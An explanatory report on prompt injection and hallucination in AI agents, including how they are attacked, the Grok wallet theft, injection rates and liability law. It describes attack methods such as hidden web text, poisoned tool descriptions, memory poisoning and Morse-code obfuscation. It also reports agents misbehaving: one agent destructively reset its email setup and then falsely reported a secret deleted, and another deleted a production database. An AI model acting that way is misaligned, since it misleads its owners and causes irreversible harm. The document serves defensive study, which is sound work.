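# Prompt injection and hallucination in AI agents: how corrupted inputs cause harmful actions, and who bears the loss

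## The path from input to action, and the parties who may bear the loss

An AI agent is a system in which a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, chooses steps toward a goal and carries them out with tools. The tools let it search the web, read email, run code, change files or send money. An ordinary chatbot only produces text and leaves a person to decide what to do with it. Businesses already use agents to write software, answer customers and schedule meetings.

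An AI agent may act on text that an attacker planted in a web page or an email to make the model do what the attacker wants, which security specialists call prompt injection. It may also act on false information that the model made up, which researchers call hallucination. OWASP (2026), a community of security experts, covers both in its list of the main risks to applications built on language models, with prompt injection first and misinformation further down, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

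When either kind of corrupted input leads to a harmful action, somebody loses money, and the agent cannot compensate them because it is not a legal person. Lawyers in Singapore and England both examined the legal consequences in 2026. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government body, convened more than 20 people from government, universities, law firms and industry. Its *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) collects their views without recommending any policy. In England, Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement on harm that nobody set out to cause. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an industry-led group, published it in July. The statement does not bind any court, as Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes. Very few AI liability cases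 have reached the courts, according to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, a summary of the statement by the law firm Burges Salmon. Both groups therefore mostly applied existing rules to new situations.

### An invoice paid to the wrong account

In a hypothetical example, a company uses an agent to read and pay the invoices it receives by email. One is a vendor's bill for $48,000.

In version A, an email contains hidden text, written by a thief, that changes the vendor's bank details. The agent follows the text and sends the $48,000 to the thief's account.

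In version B, there is no attacker. The agent reads a genuine invoice but invents an account number, and the $48,000 goes to a stranger who happens to hold that account.

The bank receives much the same payment order whether a prompt injection misled the agent or the agent hallucinated the account details. The order is in good form and the customer has the money to cover it, but it names the wrong account. Only a record of what the agent had read would show which of these errors had occurred.

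### The agent's working cycle

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Agents generally use the same loop. Software around the model assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request. It converts this text into tokens, whole numbers that each stand for an item in the model's vocabulary. The model generates more tokens, which the software converts back into text. The result is either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a request for the software to do something. The software, rather than the model, carries out the call, for example by opening an email or moving money. It then adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again.

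For the invoice, the cycle might run like this:

1. An employee in the accounts department tells the agent to pay the day's invoices.
2. The model outputs a call to the email tool.
3. The software fetches the email and adds its text to the prompt.
4. The model outputs a call to the payment tool, with an amount and an account number filled in.
5. The payment tool sends the order to the bank, and the software adds the confirmation to the prompt.
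6. The model writes a message: the invoice is paid.

Version A goes wrong at step 3, when the thief's text enters the prompt, and Version B at step 4, when the model fills in a number that no document contains. The two are alike from step 5 on, including the confirmation the employee gets at step 6.

A Codex agent could make hundreds of tool calls in this loop before it returns control to the user. Each new prompt normally contains the whole previous prompt, so whatever enters at one step is still there at the next. Because a model can only process a limited number of tokens at once, Codex replaces a prompt that grows too long with a shorter representation of the conversation so far. A wrong account number could presumably survive that shortening while the email that would expose it is lost.

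### Why instructions and data arrive as one stream

The prompt labels its items by role. Bolin lists four roles for the items in a Codex agent's first prompt, from highest to lowest priority: system, developer, user and assistant. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes another role for tool results, such as the text of a web page, which the model should use as information and never obey. An email that the agent fetches belongs under the tool label.

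But a label is only more text in the same sequence. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, explain that trusted instructions and outside material go into a single string of tokens, all processed by the same layers of the model. The architecture has no hard boundary that keeps one from acting as the other. Ye and colleagues trained classifiers on models' internal states and found that text that sounded like a user's request registered internally as one, even where the label marked it as a tool result. So in version A, the money can still be sent even if the software correctly labelled the email as outside content.

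Older software can enforce a boundary between commands and data. In an SQL injection, an attack on websites, someone types a database command into a field meant for a name or an address, and the database runs it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the typed-in data so that the database never interprets the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models can't be fixed this way, because inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". In one of his examples, a recruiter uses a system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the system to approve it for interview, and the model may treat that line as part of its instructions.

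David C's post calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using them. David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable. The outlook in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) is a little more hopeful. The survey also states that delimiters and role labels create no hard security boundary, but it treats stronger separation as an open research problem. One of its candidate solutions is a separate policy engine that decides which content may authorise an action. The two positions overlap, since this engine would sit outside the model and David C also recommends safeguards that do not depend on the model.

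### How one step's error becomes the next step's input

The single stream also matters for invented facts, because the model's earlier output goes back into the prompt and the software does not mark which parts of it are true. In an example from *AgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for tracing such errors to their origin, a model misdefines a set of regions while planning a task, the wrong definition passes into the parameters of a Python tool, and the final answer is wrong. This can happen even when the tool works correctly. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) contrasts agents, whose errors often span several steps, with ordinary text generation, where errors are mostly confined to one.

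Where several agents work together, one agent's output is another's input. SC Media, reporting on OWASP's separate list of risks for agents, describes errors and malicious actions spreading across connected agents and workflows. Errors do not always grow along the way, though. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) splits each agent's response into single factual claims, checks them, and follows the errors down a chain of agents, measuring separately those that shrink, those that grow and those that a later agent corrects. In either version of the invoice case, a second agent might catch the mistake if it compared the account number with the company's own vendor records, but it would have little to go on if it read only the first agent's summary. The correction has to come before step 5, because catching the error afterwards does not stop the transfer.

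### Prompt injection and hallucination compared

Prompt injection is text written to make a model follow instructions from someone who has no authority to give them. It is indirect, as in Version A, when the attacker places the text in material the agent reads while working, such as a web page, an email or a tool result.

A hallucination is a false statement that a model generates and presents as fact, without anyone having planted it. For agents, *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) extends the term to actions that are unfaithful to the task, the interaction history or the environment. Repeating a completed step counts, so paying the same invoice twice would be a hallucination under this broader definition. Version B is a hallucination under both definitions.

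Some corrupted input involves neither prompt injection nor hallucination. A vendor may mistype its own account number, for example. According to IMDA, one way an outsider might be at fault is by giving a business wrong information that the business's agent then relies on.

The legally important difference is that a prompt injection has an outside wrongdoer and a target, while a hallucination has neither. In version A, somebody set out to steal. The company can pursue the thief, if anyone can find them, and may have rights under fraud rules or a crime insurance policy. Anyone else the company blames can answer that the thief caused the loss. In version B, the stranger who received the money did nothing to bring it in, so the company can blame only those who built, sold, deployed or used the agent. They cannot attribute the loss to a crime. But because nobody left a known line of attack unguarded,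 the company has to show that somebody should have anticipated that the agent would invent an account number.

### The parties

IMDA's paper sorts the people around an agent into seven categories, which it offers as archetypes and not as legal definitions.

| IMDA's category | What it does | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Provides the language model | The company that trained the model |
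| Tooling provider | Provides tools the agent can call | The maker of the email or payment connection |
| Platform provider | Provides a platform for building agents | The service on which someone built the agent |
| System provider | Builds the agent | The firm that sold the agent to the company |
| Deployer | Uses the agent for its own business purposes | The company that pays its bills with it |
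| End user | Uses the agent, for work or privately | The employee who gave it the task |
| Third party | Feels the effects from outside | The unpaid vendor; the stranger in version B |

Tooling, platform and system providers are all suppliers, meaning companies other than the developer that provide a tool, a platform, a data feed or a finished agent. One organisation can hold several roles. If the company had built its invoice agent in-house, it would be both system provider and deployer. According to Burges Salmon, the UKJT statement uses a different list: data providers, foundation model developers, application developers, hosting suppliers, users and affected third parties. This list includes whoever supplied bad data, but it does not distinguish the business that deploys an agent from the person who operates it. Neither list has a category for the thief or for the bank that carries out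 the transfer.

The EU AI Act uses "deployer" more broadly than IMDA does. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a deployer as any person, company or public body using an AI system under its authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. A self-employed bookkeeper who runs an agent for work is therefore a deployer under the Act, though IMDA's scheme would class the bookkeeper as an end user. The Act's definition of "provider" is also broad, covering both the developer of a general-purpose model and a firm that markets a finished agent under its own name.

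### Whose loss it is

In both versions of the invoice case, the deployer suffers the first loss. It loses $48,000, and the vendor receives nothing. IMDA's paper mentions a real case of the same type, in which a coding agent deleted a company's production database despite safeguards. A deployer in this position will want to recover its loss from someone else, but its own choices about what the agent could do may count against it.

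The user can bear the loss instead, as when a personal assistant agent pays the wrong person from the user's account. The loss can also fall on a third party who never chose to deal with an agent, such as the vendor if it missed its own payroll because the $48,000 did not arrive. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports a milder case from Australia, in which a man wanted a place in a full fitness class and his agent allegedly broke into the booking software and took another customer's spot. When a third party bears the loss, the deployer or the user tends to become the defendant.

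### The legal routes to compensation

The company's contract with the firm that sold it the agent may state what the agent must do, who pays if it fails and up to what sum. According to Burges Salmon, the UKJT statement treats contract as generally the primary basis for allocating liability within an AI supply chain in England. Under the doctrine of privity, however, ordinarily only the parties to a contract can enforce it or owe anything under it. The vendor can therefore enforce its contract of sale with the company, but it cannot normally rely on promises that the agent's seller made to the company.

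**Negligence.** This is the main route where no contract exists, and it depends on proof of carelessness. A claimant must establish four things:

- Duty: the defendant owed the claimant a duty to take care. Singapore's courts ask whether harm was reasonably foreseeable, whether the two parties were in a close enough relationship, and whether any reason of policy speaks against a duty.
- Breach: the defendant took less care than the law required, perhaps by letting the agent pay an account that nobody had checked.
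- Causation: the breach led to the loss. If the money would have gone astray even with proper care, the claim fails.
- Damage: the claimant suffered a loss that it can prove and quantify, and the loss is not too remote, meaning that it is of a foreseeable type.

IMDA describes these elements as broadly the same across common law countries, the group whose private law grew out of England's.

Under **strict liability**, the claimant need not prove carelessness, but usually has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Whether an agent counts as a product depends on the place and the date. In England, strict product liability currently covers AI built into physical goods but probably not pure software. A revised EU directive extends it to defective AI systems placed on the market after 9 December 2026. According to Axios, a core dispute over AI agents is whether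 liability should be strict or limited to failures to take reasonable precautions.

If none of these routes succeeds, whoever suffered the loss bears it. In both versions of the invoice case, that is the company that deployed the agent, unless its bank or an insurer has to reimburse it.

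## How planted instructions make an agent act

The thief in version A of the invoice case needed five things to happen to collect the $48,000. The thief had to put text where the agent would look, the agent had to read it, and the model had to follow it as an instruction. The agent also needed permission to pay a new account, and the money had to leave by a route that nobody blocked. Most indirect injections go through these stages, although an attacker who only wants to destroy something does not need the last one.

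### Where the text goes, and how the agent comes to read it

Anyone who runs a website can write instructions into it that human visitors never see. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for such text. About 70% of the injections they found were in parts of a page that a browser does not display, such as comments in the code, metadata and the headers that a server sends ahead of the page. Styling hid many of the others from readers. An attacker doesn't need to own the site. In the largest part of the data, site operators had written 80.6% of the injections, but 17.6% came in material from outsiders, such as job adverts, and 1.8% in users' comments and posts. An agent encounters this text when it follows a search result or link to the page. Whether the model sees a hidden comment depends on whether the agent works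 from the page's underlying code or from extracted text.

Email makes it easier to target a particular agent, because the attacker needs only an address and an agent that manages an inbox will open whatever arrives there. Gavish (2026) warns in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that an injection may work without any input from the user. For example, some agents run on a timer. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) describe one such system in *Agents of Chaos*. OpenClaw, an open-source program for running a personal agent, by default prompts the model every 30 minutes to go through a checklist, which can include answering email. A malicious message that arrives at night could therefore make the agent act before anyone gets to the office.

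Tool descriptions are a less obvious channel. The maker of each tool writes a short text describing what the tool does and when to call it, and the agent's software puts this text in the prompt before the work begins. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) recounts how researchers at Invariant Labs exploited this in April 2025, using two servers that supplied tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to agents. One was a genuine WhatsApp connection, and the other offered a random fact of the day. After a while the second server changed its description to include instructions about the WhatsApp tool, and the agent sent the user's message history to an attacker's phone number. Asking the user to approve the malicious tool would not have helped, because the agent sent the messages with the WhatsApp tool, which the user had already approved.

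An injection can last longer if it enters an agent's stored memory. An OpenClaw agent keeps its operating instructions in text files, which the software adds to the prompt on every turn, and its long-term memories in another file. The agent can rewrite all of these files, so an attacker who gets a sentence into one of them may not need to reach the agent again. According to SmarterArticles, a July 2026 report by Check Point Research describes attackers planting configuration files that agents load and trust from one session to the next. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that separate research teams made four attacks on agents within ten days that month, including one that used poisoned memory. Another worked against Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent.

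An injection stored in memory is also harder to trace. If the invoice agent had saved the thief's bank details in March and used them in May, the record of the May payment might show only the agent reading its own notes. An investigator could easily mistake version A for version B.

Finally, the text can come from another agent. If one agent accepts requests from a second, anyone who can influence what the second agent writes can use it to pass instructions to the first. The attacker may not need to corrupt the second agent, as the Grok theft described below shows.

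### What turns obedience into harm

A model may follow planted text because instructions and data reach it in one stream. Khodayari and colleagues measured how much a web page's structure helps models tell the two apart. In 5,200 trials, they had 13 models summarise pages that contained injections, using four page formats. With plain text, smaller models followed the planted instructions in up to 8% of trials. With formats that kept structural cues, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. Presumably the markup helps a model recognise that a stray comment is not part of the article.

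A model that obeys a planted instruction in a test like this only writes a bad summary. How much harm an agent can cause depends on its permissions. Google's April 2026 post *AI threats in the wild* describes web pages containing commands that try to delete all the files on a user's machine. An agent that only reads can't carry out those commands, but one that can run code could destroy the user's files.

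To leak private data, an agent needs permission to read it and permission to send it out. An assistant that handles email normally has both. In August 2026, researchers described an attack that made Microsoft 365 Copilot give away a password from a user's inbox, according to Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026). A separate team got xAI's chatbot Grok to leak users' chats and other personal information. That team had told xAI about the problem in June, but the attack still worked when the article appeared.

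A manipulated agent often sends out stolen data or money through an action it performs every day. In Invariant Labs' example, the stolen messages left as an ordinary WhatsApp message, and in version A the stolen money leaves as an invoice payment. Software that watches for unusual kinds of action would flag neither, because only the recipient is wrong.

Attackers can also disguise the text they plant. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* lists Morse code and base64, a way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols, among the common techniques. A filter that searches for suspicious phrases will miss them in Morse code, but a language model can often translate the message easily.

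### The theft from Grok's wallet

On 4 May 2026, Bankrbot, an automated payment agent on the social network X, reported sending 3 billion DRB tokens, a cryptocurrency, to a stranger. The tokens came from a wallet linked to Grok's X account.

Grok replies in public when people on X write to it. Bankrbot, a bot owned by the company Bankr, carries out cryptocurrency transactions that people request in everyday language, including in posts. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including Grok's. The Bankr developer known as 0xDeployer said that nobody at xAI administered Grok's wallet and that whoever controlled the X account controlled the money. Anyone who could get Grok to post the right sentence therefore had a chance of spending from the wallet.

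The thief first needed to widen the wallet's permissions. BeInCrypto reports that the thief sent the wallet a Bankr Club Membership, a unique digital token that unlocked the agent's full ability to make transfers. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* also says the thief sent the membership. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* is more cautious, saying that the thief identified a membership token in the wallet beforehand and that the token appears to have expanded the wallet's transfer privileges. If the thief did send it, an outsider was able to increase the agent's power to spend money by sending it a token.

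The thief then posted a message on X in Morse code, mixed with other distracting formatting. The thief later deleted the post, so this reconstruction relies on what other people posted at the time. Grok reportedly translated the Morse code into plain English and published it in a reply that tagged Bankrbot and asked it to send the tokens. Bankrbot treated this as a payment order from the wallet's owner and transferred the tokens on Base, a blockchain network. The recipient quickly moved them to a second wallet and sold them, and the thief's X profile disappeared within minutes of the transaction.

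Bankr's team said that a prompt injection had made Grok issue a transfer instruction. That is accurate but emphasizes Grok's role, when Grok had only translated a message for a user. CryptoSlate attributes the failure to the handoff, where Bankrbot treated a public reply as an authorized payment order. Bankr's history supports this reading. 0xDeployer said that an earlier version of Bankr's agent had ignored Grok's replies to prevent one model from injecting another, and that the latest rewrite lacked this protection. Bankr has since added a stronger block.

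Estimates of the loss range from about $150,000 to $200,000. BeInCrypto gives roughly $150,000, but also says the tokens were worth nearly $174,000 at the time. CryptoSlate gives a range of $155,000 to $200,000, the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* gives $150,000 to $200,000, and the AI Incident Database gives about $200,000.

According to 0xDeployer, 80% of the funds were returned. By the estimates above, the other 20% was worth about $30,000 to $40,000. Some reports described this unreturned share as an informal bug bounty, a reward for finding a security flaw. The DRB Task Force, a group that spoke up for the token's community, called the incident theft and said the attacker offered to return 80% only after the community obtained the attacker's personal details.

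It is less clear who bore the loss. The wallet was left short, but 0xDeployer said that neither Bankr nor xAI staff controlled it, and these accounts don't identify either company as the victim. Bankr proposed to settle the remaining 20% with the DRB community, which suggests that the token's holders had the strongest practical interest in it. The reports don't establish that the holders had a legal claim.

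An unconfirmed report describes an earlier theft from the same wallet. Neither CryptoSlate nor BeInCrypto mentions that theft in its account of the May attack, though both describe the earlier removal of the block on Grok's replies.

### Twenty researchers against six agents

Shapira and colleagues studied agents with far broader powers than Grok and Bankrbot, which each had a fairly narrow job. They used OpenClaw to set up six agents. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, whose weights are public, and two ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, kept its memory between conversations, and could use email and the chat service Discord. The agents could run commands without restriction, in some cases with administrator rights, and could edit their own operating instructions. Over two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to break them.

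Many of the successful attacks involved no hidden text. Someone other than the agent's owner (the person who had set it up and controlled it) wrote to the agent and asked for something. This still counts as prompt injection under the definition used here, because the sender had no authority to give the instruction.

One researcher approached an agent called Ash about some lost emails, rejected its suggestions, accused it of breaching privacy and then said that time was running out. The researcher asked for a list of recent messages, and Ash returned 124 records with senders and subject lines, most of them unrelated to the researcher. After a further request, Ash handed over the full text of nine unrelated emails.

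The wording of a request could matter more than its effect. In another test, the owner's mailbox contained a US Social Security number, a bank account number and medical details. The agent refused when a stranger asked directly for the Social Security number, but sent the whole email unredacted when the stranger asked for that instead.

In a third test, a researcher who was not Ash's owner told it a secret by email and later pressed it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting individual emails, so it suggested resetting its entire email setup, asked for confirmation, and went ahead when the researcher agreed. It then falsely reported that the secret was gone. The owner found the message still in the mailbox on the email provider's website. The reset had also cut off Ash's access to email, and the owner had to reinstall the software by hand.

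The other case studies include agents that got stuck in wasteful loops, accepted an impostor as their owner, and passed unsafe practices to one another. Some attacks failed, including a prompt injection broadcast to the agents and a request for help with email spoofing (forging the sender's address), which an agent refused.

Shapira and colleagues counted at least ten significant security breaches, but they did not set out to estimate how often such failures happen, reasoning that a single counterexample is enough to show that a vulnerability exists. The setup also favoured the attackers, since the software was at an early stage and the agents had almost no restrictions on their tools. A company whose invoice agent can only read mail and draft payments would face a smaller range of possible damage. Still, the attackers needed no technical skill for the email disclosures, just a plausible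 story and some persistence.

### How often injections succeed

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes prompt injection results in its system cards, the reports it releases with new models. These results show that the setting can matter more than the model. VentureBeat reported that, in the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, all 200 attempts failed in a constrained coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. In that second setting, the chance of at least one breach rose steeply with repeated attempts.

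Coding agents still fall for some attacks. Digital Applied (2026) cites a later pair of figures from the June card for Claude Fable 5. These figures are based on adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the target instead of repeating a fixed text.

| Model and setting | Attempts | Attack success | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, constrained coding, no safeguards | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
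| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| The same | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| The same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Fable 5, coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |

Anthropic's models seem to have improved since then. The company's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test it reports. Anthropic ran its agent tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production, so they measure the model more than the finished product. The card also states that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*,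 reports a large gain in October for a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5. This matters because businesses tend to give cheap models repetitive work, such as sorting incoming email, that exposes them to outsiders' text.

Outside tests give mixed results. Claude Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, had the best result then recorded on a prompt injection benchmark by Gray Swan, an outside tester, according to Anthropic's June card. But Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) reports on a review of 100 agents already in use, which found that only 11% would withstand a single hostile document. Coding agents and agents that operate a computer were the most exposed. The 11% is a share of products, while Anthropic's figures are rates of successful attack, so they aren't directly comparable. Both findings could be true, because a supplier can put a resistant model into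 an agent with excessive permissions, and many agents run on weaker models.

A low success rate can also understate the risk, because attackers can try again. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 1% per attempt, 300 attempts have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If Fable 5's 0.41% is a rate per attempt, 200 independent attempts would have about a 56% chance. Hundreds of attempts are plausible because an extra email costs an attacker almost nothing.

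Real attempts are rarely independent, though, so the formula can be far off. For Opus 4.6, the measured success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% after 200. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth and reached practically 100% long before the 200th. Attempts must have almost always failed in some test scenarios and succeeded quickly in others.

Suppose an attack works 10% of the time against one agent in ten and never works against the other nine. The average success rate is 1%, but 300 attempts on a randomly chosen agent will succeed at least once only about 10% of the time, because nine agents in ten are immune. The 95% figure is therefore too high whenever fixed differences between targets account for much of the average. It can also be too low if the attacker learns from each failure. The average is of limited use to a deployer that has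 no idea whether its own agent is in the vulnerable group.

Attack counts can also mislead. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes research suggesting that a large collection of attacks may consist of one attack repeated many times. Withstanding thousands of these is weaker evidence of an agent's safety than withstanding thousands of different attacks. The same research found that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, so a supplier can't assume that adding attacks to the training will make its product safer.

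### Attacks found outside the laboratory

A success rate measures how often attacks on an agent work, but the risk also depends on how many attacks there are. To find out what instructions people are planting, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages. Its researchers first looked for phrases from known injections. Most of the matches were harmless, such as security articles discussing prompt injection, so they had Google's Gemini model judge whether each suspicious passage belonged naturally on its page. People then checked the passages that remained.

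Many of the real injections were pranks, such as hidden requests for an assistant to change its tone. Some website owners wanted AI summaries to include useful context, some wanted assistants to recommend their business over competitors, and others wanted to keep AI agents away. One tried to lure agents to a second page that loads text forever, which could waste a deployer's time and money.

Google found only a few attempts at data theft. They looked crude, and the one example in its post was a website author's experiment. The file-deleting commands also seemed unlikely to work. Google concluded that attackers had not yet used the more advanced published techniques on a large scale. But when it scanned several versions of the archive, it found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The post gives no count for that category, so the increase could be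 from a very small base.

Khodayari and colleagues processed about half of the October 2025 Common Crawl archive and confirmed 12,075 prompt injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly eight pages in every million. Data from Censys and Shodan, which scan machines connected to the internet, brought the total to 15,387. Of these, 95% came from 54 templates, and the most common template was an instruction to produce random numbers. About 4,000 injections were meant to protect a site's content, 3,000 to identify AI bots and 1,500 to improve somebody's reputation.

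So most of the people behind these injections are not thieves like the one in version A. A deployer may lose money because its agent read a page and returned nonsense, when the "attacker" was a publisher trying to stop machines from copying its articles. It is much less obvious that the publisher did anything wrong than that a thief did.

Security companies report faster growth. According to SmarterArticles, Check Point's detections of indirect injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to almost 1% of all the prompts it observed. This proportion is far higher than the web crawl's, but it counts prompts instead of pages, and the detections may include failed attacks and false matches like those Google had trouble with. An increase is still plausible. By August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) was reporting that criminals were developing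 tools to use against AI agents.

Both web studies began by searching for known phrases, so they would probably have missed an instruction in Morse code. They also provide little evidence about attacks aimed at a particular victim. Common Crawl leaves out most social media, including X, where the Grok theft began, and it can't reach email inboxes. A thief who wants to redirect one company's invoice payment has little reason to put the instruction on a public web page.

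## How invented facts become actions

In version B of the invoice case, the model invented a plausible account number when it should have stopped and asked for the real one.

### Why models state falsehoods with confidence

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named a fund that trades on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none answered "I don't know".

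The paper, published in *Nature*, traces such answers to two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. It soon makes few spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns. It can't work out a person's birthday that way, so it can learn the date only if the text mentions it often enough. But it also learns what a birthday looks like, so it will complete "was born on" with a date whether or not it has learned the right one.

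Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing two tasks, writing a true statement and judging whether a given statement is true. Any language model can do the judging: count a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Suppose it judges an even mix of true statements and random false ones. The paper proves that

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − |V|/|E| − δ

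Here |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of possible errors, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies. For birthdays the last two terms are small, since each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones. A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones must therefore often write false ones. In a simplified setting, a model hallucinates after pretraining at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

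A vendor's account number is arbitrary, like a birthday, so a model can't infer it from general patterns. Putting the right answer in the prompt helps but doesn't guarantee a correct response. In an earlier version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 every time, although the word in the prompt has only one.

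Later training removes many of these errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the rest survive because of how the industry grades models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores better on average than declining to answer. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined. In the 2025 version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as simply right or wrong, including SWE-bench, which tests whether models can repair software.

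As a remedy, they propose stating the penalty for an error in the question itself. If a correct answer earns one point and an error loses three, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. Some rankings have begun to penalise guessing. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, now bases 5% of its main index on avoiding hallucination, though accuracy on the same test counts for 10%.

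The paper, written mostly by OpenAI researchers, puts much of the blame on benchmarks that the whole industry shares. But each developer still chooses which scores to train for and how to use human feedback, which *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) identifies as another cause. Raters often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one, so training on their ratings rewards a model for confidently stating invented facts.

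*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a more pessimistic argument that hallucination is unavoidable, based on a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. The proof is less troubling for a payment agent because the agent doesn't have to answer every question. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model would never state a falsehood if it always answered "I don't know", though it would be useless. The same survey of explanations cites evidence that larger models carry usable internal signals of their own uncertainty. An agent could in principle use such a signal to stop when an account number is missing.

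### From a false statement to a tool call

When a chatbot states a falsehood, a person normally reads it before anything happens. The reader may still believe it, like the passenger in the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, who relied on a chatbot's wrong statement about a refund. But unless somebody has built in a pause, an agent's software carries out a tool call as soon as the model outputs it, before anyone can question a falsehood behind it.

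A tool call also hides the model's uncertainty. In a written answer, a model can add "probably" or "please check this". A payment tool's account number field has no room for such a caveat, so a guessed number looks exactly like a copied one.

The consequences depend on what the model got wrong. It may invent a fact about the outside world, as Claude did when it described PGGB as a fund. Someone who read that in a chat might waste a few minutes looking for the fund, but an agent with access to a brokerage account might buy a different fund with a similar name.

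A model may also invent an identifier, such as an account number, a file name or the citation of a court case. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) tested code-writing models on packages for the programming language Go. More than half of the addresses they gave on the software-hosting site GitHub were invented. The models correctly placed the packages on GitHub but made up the repository names. An invented identifier often does no harm, because nothing exists under that name and the tool returns an error. Version B costs the company $48,000 only because the invented account number happens to belong to a stranger.

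An agent can also have a false belief about the state of the system it is working on. In July 2026, Antipov reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups saved only some of the data. Unlike an invented account number, the database was real, and the same command would have been harmless in the test environment.

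Finally, an agent may falsely report that it has finished a task, as the OpenClaw agent Ash did when it claimed to have deleted a secret. A false report may do no damage by itself, but it delays fixing the underlying problem. If the invoice agent reports a failed payment as complete, the company may not find out until the vendor complains.

### Invented package names

Programmers build software partly from packages, ready-made code that they download from public registries. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A coding agent can install a package with a single command. If the model has invented the package's name, the installation normally fails and the agent tries something else.

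Criminals can make the installation succeed by registering the invented name themselves, which security specialists call slopsquatting. An attacker asks models many programming questions, collects the names of nonexistent packages they suggest, and uploads malicious code under those names. When a model later invents the same name for another user, the installation command fetches the attacker's code. The attacker doesn't have to contact the victim or tamper with the model. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, puts the cost of a large search for invented names at about $1,160, and registering a name is free.

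In the main early study of invented software packages, Spracklen and colleagues examined 576,000 code samples from 16 models released up to mid-2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models.

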